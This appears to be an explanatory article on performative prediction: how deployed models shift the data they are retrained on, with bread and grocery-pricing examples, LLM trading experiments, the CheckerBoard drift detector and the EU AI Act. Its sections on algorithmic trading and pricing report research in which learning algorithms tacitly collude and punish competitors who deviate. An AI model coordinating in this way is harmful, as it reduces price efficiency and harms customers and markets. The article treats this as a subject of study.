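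Suppose a shop gives bread more shelf space when its model forecasts higher sales, so that daily sales are 40 + 0.6 × forecast. A forecast of 120 leads to sales of 112. Retrained on those sales, the model forecasts 112 and the shop sells about 107. After the next retraining it sells about 104, and with further retraining sales approach 100, where the forecast equals sales.

At 100 the model is performatively stable, because retraining it on its own data returns the same model. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A different model might still do better on the data it would itself produce. The paper also distinguishes learning from steering. A shop whose customers switch unpredictably between two brands can improve its forecasts by studying the customers, which is learning,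 or by dropping one of the brands, which is steering.

Repeated retraining is certain to converge if the factor ε × β/γ is below 1. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. β is how strongly a change in the data shifts the slope of the error measure, and γ is how sharply that measure curves around its minimum. The factor works like the loop gain of a trading rule. In the bread example, β and γ both equal 1 and the factor is 0.6, so each retraining removes 40% of the remaining gap to the stable forecast, which is 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100.

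Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add changes that the model did not cause:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) × D(θ) + α_t × P_t

P_t is the distribution of outside data at time t, and α_t is its share of the total. Suppose half of the bread customers respond to the display and half ignore it, and that sales would be 100 if every customer ignored it. Sales are then 70 + 0.3 × forecast, and the stable forecast is still 100. When a bakery opens nearby, that outside figure drops to 80. Sales fall by 10 at once, the model lowers its forecast, the display shrinks, and sales settle at 85.7. The bakery caused 10 points of the decline and the shop's own response caused another 4.3, but the sales record shows only a smooth fall of 14.3.

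Outside data make retraining more stable by shrinking the factor to (1 − α) × ε × β/γ, but they also move the target that retraining approaches. Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit data on 30,000 people, simulating applicants who adjust their features to raise their scores. Retraining did better with a quickly falling α when the outside data jumped at random each round, and best with α = 1 when the outside data stayed fixed. Both the theory and the experiment assume α is known, but an operator has to estimate it.

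### Trading terms in the new framework

| Trading term | Equivalent for an AI operator | Place in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Own footprint | Model-induced drift, the change in data that the system's own deployment causes | D(θ) |
| Crowd footprint | Changes caused by other operators' similar models | Usually hidden in P |
| Regime change | A lasting change that would have happened without any of these models | A lasting shift in P |
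| Price impact per dollar (λ) | How far people's behavior moves when the model changes | ε |
| Liquidity | How much the model can do before people change their behavior | High when ε is low |
| Loop gain | How much of one change survives into the next retraining | (1 − α) × ε × β/γ |

The formula has two sources of data, while the trading analysis has three causes. P covers everything that the operator's model does not affect, so a competitor's identical model counts as part of the environment. Any part of the competitor's behavior that is a reaction to the operator's model belongs in D(θ) instead. An operator who estimated α perfectly would still not know how much of P came from a crowd.

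### AI systems that trade

AI traders are the closest case, because they act on the same prices and compete for the same liquidity as other funds. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd, meaning that they ignore their private information and copy the majority. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Traders take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

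Depending on the version of the experiment, four language models followed their own signals in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. In 0 to 9% of decisions, the models made the same trade whatever their signal was, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did this, they usually traded against the majority.

The models also shared a weakness. They traded sensibly when green meant good news and red meant bad, but gave very few rational answers when Hansen and Lee swapped the colors. Such an error would affect every firm that used the models.

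The low rate of herding gives only limited reassurance about crowding, because the experiment drew each trader's signal separately. If ten funds receive independent signals that are each right 70% of the time, all ten are wrong together about six times in a million. If they all get the signal from one model reading the same news, they are wrong together 30% of the time, even though none copies another. Hansen and Lee leave this problem to other researchers. The models they used date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

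Experiments in which the models' own orders set the price give mixed results. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded for 20 rounds. Prices rose above the asset's fundamental value, then fell back, whether all traders used the same model or different models competed, so variety alone did not prevent a bubble. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which used six agents and 50 periods, found that behavior varied widely between models. Henning and colleagues, whom Hansen and Lee cite, found prices close to fundamental value.

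Learning traders can also coordinate without a shared model. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who know an asset's true value and learn by trial and error how much to trade on it. Each trader estimates the value of every possible action in every situation and updates the estimate after each trade:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit + discounted value of the next situation)

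Here a is the weight on the latest result. The trader usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It sometimes picks one at random, but does so less often over time.

The traders learned to hold back, which earned them more than competing would have. In markets with little random trading, they could tell from the price when one of them had traded heavily. All the traders then traded aggressively for a while, which punished the one who had not held back.

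In noisier markets, they traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose that heavy trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 5, that the learning rate a is 0.1, and that the next situation has no value. An unlucky loss of 90 lowers the estimate for heavy trading from 10 to 0, so the trader stops choosing it and rarely discovers the mistake. A lucky gain of 110 raises the estimate to 20, but the trader keeps trading heavily and the estimate drifts back to 10. Only the unlucky error lasts, because the trader's choices determine what data it receives.

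In both kinds of market, prices became less informative and liquidity fell. A firm that looked only at its own algorithm's profits could credit the algorithm's skill for gains that came from competitors' restraint. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. That matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it doesn't change the effect on prices.

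Financial supervisors are also concerned about many firms relying on few models. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) summarises reports from the BIS, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The risks identified in these reports include dependence on a few outside suppliers and correlated behavior across institutions. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains why correlation matters: a market can work well even with naive traders, as long as their errors are independent, but traders running the same model may share their errors. These are warnings about what could happen. To measure the risk, supervisors would need to know which firms use which models for which decisions.

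### A pricing model from launch to complaints

The same procedure can apply outside finance. For example, a grocery chain with 500 shops might use a model to forecast demand for each product and set its price.

The chain can calculate the loop gain before launch. Suppose the model raises a price by 0.3% for each 1% rise in forecast demand, and a 1% higher price lowers sales by 2%. Each 1% rise in the forecast reduces sales by 0.6%, so the loop gain is −0.6. A 10% surge in demand appears in the sales data as a rise of 10%, then 4%, then 7.6%, and eventually settles at 6.25%. If the model raised prices by 0.5% or more for each 1% rise in the forecast, the swings would never die out.

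While the model runs, the chain has to store every prediction alongside its inputs and the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that these records are generally not enough if the model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. The chain then cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the inputs, just as a fund cannot if it always trades in proportion to its forecast.

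Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions, any one of which solves the problem: the predictions contain some randomness, the deployed model is much more complex than the real relationship, or the predictions come in steps. For example, if the chain's model rounds prices to the nearest ten cents, two products with almost identical forecasts can receive different prices, and comparing their sales shows the effect of the price difference.

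They also calculate the error that results from ignoring the effect. If each extra point in a prediction raises the outcome by 0.3 points, and a new model's predictions differ from the old model's by 10 points, forecasts fitted to the old data will be wrong by 3 points after the switch.

The chain keeps 100 randomly chosen shops on the old pricing rules as a holdout. Before launch, 10% of customers in each group complained each month. Three months after launch, 18% complain in the shops that use the model and 15% in the holdout. The chain attributes the holdout's 5-point rise to outside causes, such as higher wholesale prices, and the additional 3-point rise in the other shops to the model.

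If the standard deviation of the change across shops is 4 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.45 points. The model's effect is then probably between 2.1 and 3.9 points. This calculation has to count shops rather than customers because the chain randomised shops.

### When the holdout is affected too

The subtraction assumes the model has no effect on the holdout shops, but all 500 shops share a warehouse. If the model's discounts cause surges in demand, the holdout shops run out of stock too, and their customers complain. Suppose this accounts for 2 of the 5 points in the holdout. Outside causes then explain only 3 points, so the model caused 5 of the 8 points in its own shops.

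The chain can test for this by varying the share of shops that use the model in each region. Suppose complaints in the holdout shops rise by 5 points where 80% of shops use the model, and by 3.5 points where 20% do. Extending the line to a region where no shops use the model gives an outside change of 3 points. The method assumes the relationship is a straight line, and it needs many regions. With ten regions of each kind and a standard deviation of 2 points between regions, the standard error of the 1.5-point gap would be about 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

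The chain cannot measure the crowd footprint with a holdout, even one that its own model does not touch. Suppose rival chains use pricing software built on the same base model. They raise prices on the same products in the same weeks, customers can't find a cheaper shop, and complaints rise everywhere. If this accounts for 3 of the holdout's 5 points, the chain will wrongly attribute those 3 points to the environment instead of the rivals' models.

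| What is true | Outside causes | Rivals' models | Own model | Total rise in model shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holdout is clean and there is no crowd | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| The chain's model also affects the holdout | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Rivals use the same base model | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Both problems occur | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |

In the last row, nothing outside has changed. In all four cases, the chain would see 8 points in the model shops and 5 in the holdout.

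To check for crowding, the chain can compare holdout shops in towns where rivals use the software with holdout shops in towns where rivals don't. This comparison is imperfect because rivals may have adopted the software in towns where prices were already rising. The software supplier could run a better test by releasing an update in randomly chosen towns first. That would randomise the crowd's behaviour, which no single fund or shop can do.

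A crowd also distorts what the model learns. If this chain alone raises a price by 1%, its sales fall by 2%. If its rivals raise their prices too, its sales might fall by only 1%. A model retrained on ordinary records would therefore learn that customers are less sensitive to price, while random price changes made by this chain alone would still show the 2% loss. A gap between the two estimates is a sign of crowding, much as co-impact is in trading records.

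Rivals may also coordinate without sharing a model. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two sellers whose learning algorithms saw only market prices and their own profits. The algorithms could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations they had learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable. Since 50,000 periods take 35 days at one price change a minute but 137 years at one a day, algorithms that reprice groceries daily are unlikely to learn to collude from live trading alone.

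What the chain should do depends on how many of the 8 points the model caused. Suppose the model adds $1.5 million a month in profit, and each point of complaints it causes costs $0.4 million in lost customers. The chain should keep the model if it caused 3 points, which would cost $1.2 million, but switch it off if it caused 5, which would cost $2 million. While it investigates, the chain can cap price rises, stop retraining and quarantine the data from the affected weeks, as a fund would during an unwind.

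### A detector for model-induced drift

Standard monitoring software detects that data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a detector called CheckerBoard to fill this gap. They use the term "performative drift" for model-induced drift. The detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern:

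1. It divides the cases into groups by one feature, such as an applicant's income, and gives each group a label, such as "approve" or "reject".
2. After a set number of cases, 1,000 by default, it swaps the labels.
3. Within each stretch, it compares the first 100 cases with the last 100 and measures how their mix has changed. It does this separately for cases that the pattern labelled correctly and incorrectly.
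4. After 100,000 cases, it compares the two sets of changes using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks them all and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

If approvals encourage similar people to apply, applications grow in whichever group is being approved under the pattern, and the growth moves to the other group when the labels are swapped. There is no reason to expect an outside trend to switch groups at the same times.

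Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data, with 50 runs for each setting. These are the detection rates from two of their experiments:

| Strength of feedback | Predictions discourage similar cases | Predictions encourage similar cases, for one label only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

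The false alarm rate was between 0 and 20% across the experiments. The paper describes this as low, but its significance threshold implies a rate of about 1%. If one system in ten has strong feedback, and the detector catches every such system but also raises false alarms on 10% of the others, only about 53% of its alarms will be correct.

The detector assumes that outside changes are slow or rare compared with the length of a stretch. If a cluster of cases drifts from one group to another before the labels swap, the detector can mistake this for feedback. It also needs enough cases of each kind, and it failed in every test on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraud. Once a model has reached a stable point, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect, however large the model's past effect was.

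Operators who monitor only accuracy can miss feedback, because self-fulfilling predictions can make a model more accurate. DDM, an older detector that looks for rising error rates, missed the feedback in every simulation for this reason. ADWIN, another older detector, looks for changes in the data. It found all but the weakest feedback when paired with a model that caused it, but it cannot tell feedback from outside change.

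Nobody had yet tested CheckerBoard on real feedback. The researchers found no data sets with known performative drift, so they added simulated drift to real records on water quality, loans and card fraud. The detector requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose, which may be unacceptable in medicine or lending. It detects whether the operator's own predictions cause drift, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect or detect crowding among models.

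*Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that each retraining can cause new drift, and proposes a classifier designed to withstand drift instead. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) introduces CaDrift, a simulator that generates drift with known causes inside and outside the system. Developers can use it to check whether a detector identifies the right cause.

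### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

A market price summarises everyone's actions in one number that updates within moments. Most AI operators have nothing similar. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and may have replaced its model several times by then. It also never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, whereas a fund can see the price of a stock it decided not to buy.

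Investigators were able to reconstruct the flash crash of 2010 because exchanges record the time of every order. An AI operator can record its own predictions just as precisely, but it usually can't record what people did because of them, such as when a customer sees a higher price in a store and decides not to buy.

In markets, the partial reversal of a price move suggests that trading caused it, but people may never return to their old habits after an operator withdraws a model. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, the basic theory of performative prediction ignores this because it assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first.

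An effect can also appear to reverse when it hasn't. Suppose 180 of every 1,000 customers complain about the grocery chain's prices, and 80 of those leave for good. The complaint rate drops from 18% to 10.9%, close to its original level, because the chain has lost many of the customers who complained. Similarly, text that people generate with an AI system and publish can enter the training data of later systems, where it remains after the operator withdraws the original system.

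Randomising, however, is often cheaper outside markets. With complaint rates of 18% and 15%, an online shop needs about 25,600 customers, including 2,560 in the holdout, to measure the difference to within 1.5 points. A shop with 100,000 customers a day can enrol that many in about six hours, and if the model earns an extra $0.50 per customer, the holdout costs about $1,280. The fund that cancelled orders at random took 90 trading days and gave up about $1.8 million in profit, although its data were no noisier than the shop's. The saving disappears where a random decision could deny someone a loan or medical treatment.

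### What to record before re-baselining

After re-baselining, any harm the model has already caused no longer triggers an alarm. An assurance file is the record that lets someone outside the team check the decision. For the grocery chain it could contain the following:

| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Predictions and actions | Every forecast and price, with its inputs, time and model version, and whether the price was random |
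| Holdout | 100 shops, drawn at random before launch; the shared warehouse is a known route by which the model can affect them |
| Similar models | Rivals using the same supplier, by town, with the dates of updates; unknown in 40 towns |
| Causes of the change | Own model 3 to 5 points, rivals' models 0 to 3, outside causes 0 to 5 |
| Quarantined data | First and last day, including any recovery |
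| Comparison of models | Errors of the frozen and retrained models on later holdout data that neither used |
| Decision | Who approved it, when and why, and what result would reverse it |

Given these entries, the approver should refuse the new baseline of 18%. The evidence allows for an outside change of 0 to 5 points, but the new baseline would hide all 8 points. The risk grows with repeated resets. If the model adds 3 points every quarter and the chain resets the baseline each time, the baseline will include 12 points of the model's effect after a year. The chain should therefore keep measuring against the original baseline even after it approves a new one.

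### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they are on the market or in use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

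The article would cover a bank's credit-scoring model that keeps learning, but not models for grocery pricing or share trading, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It does not specify whether a model that its operator retrains every few months "continues to learn". It also sets no test for how much of a change in the data the system caused.
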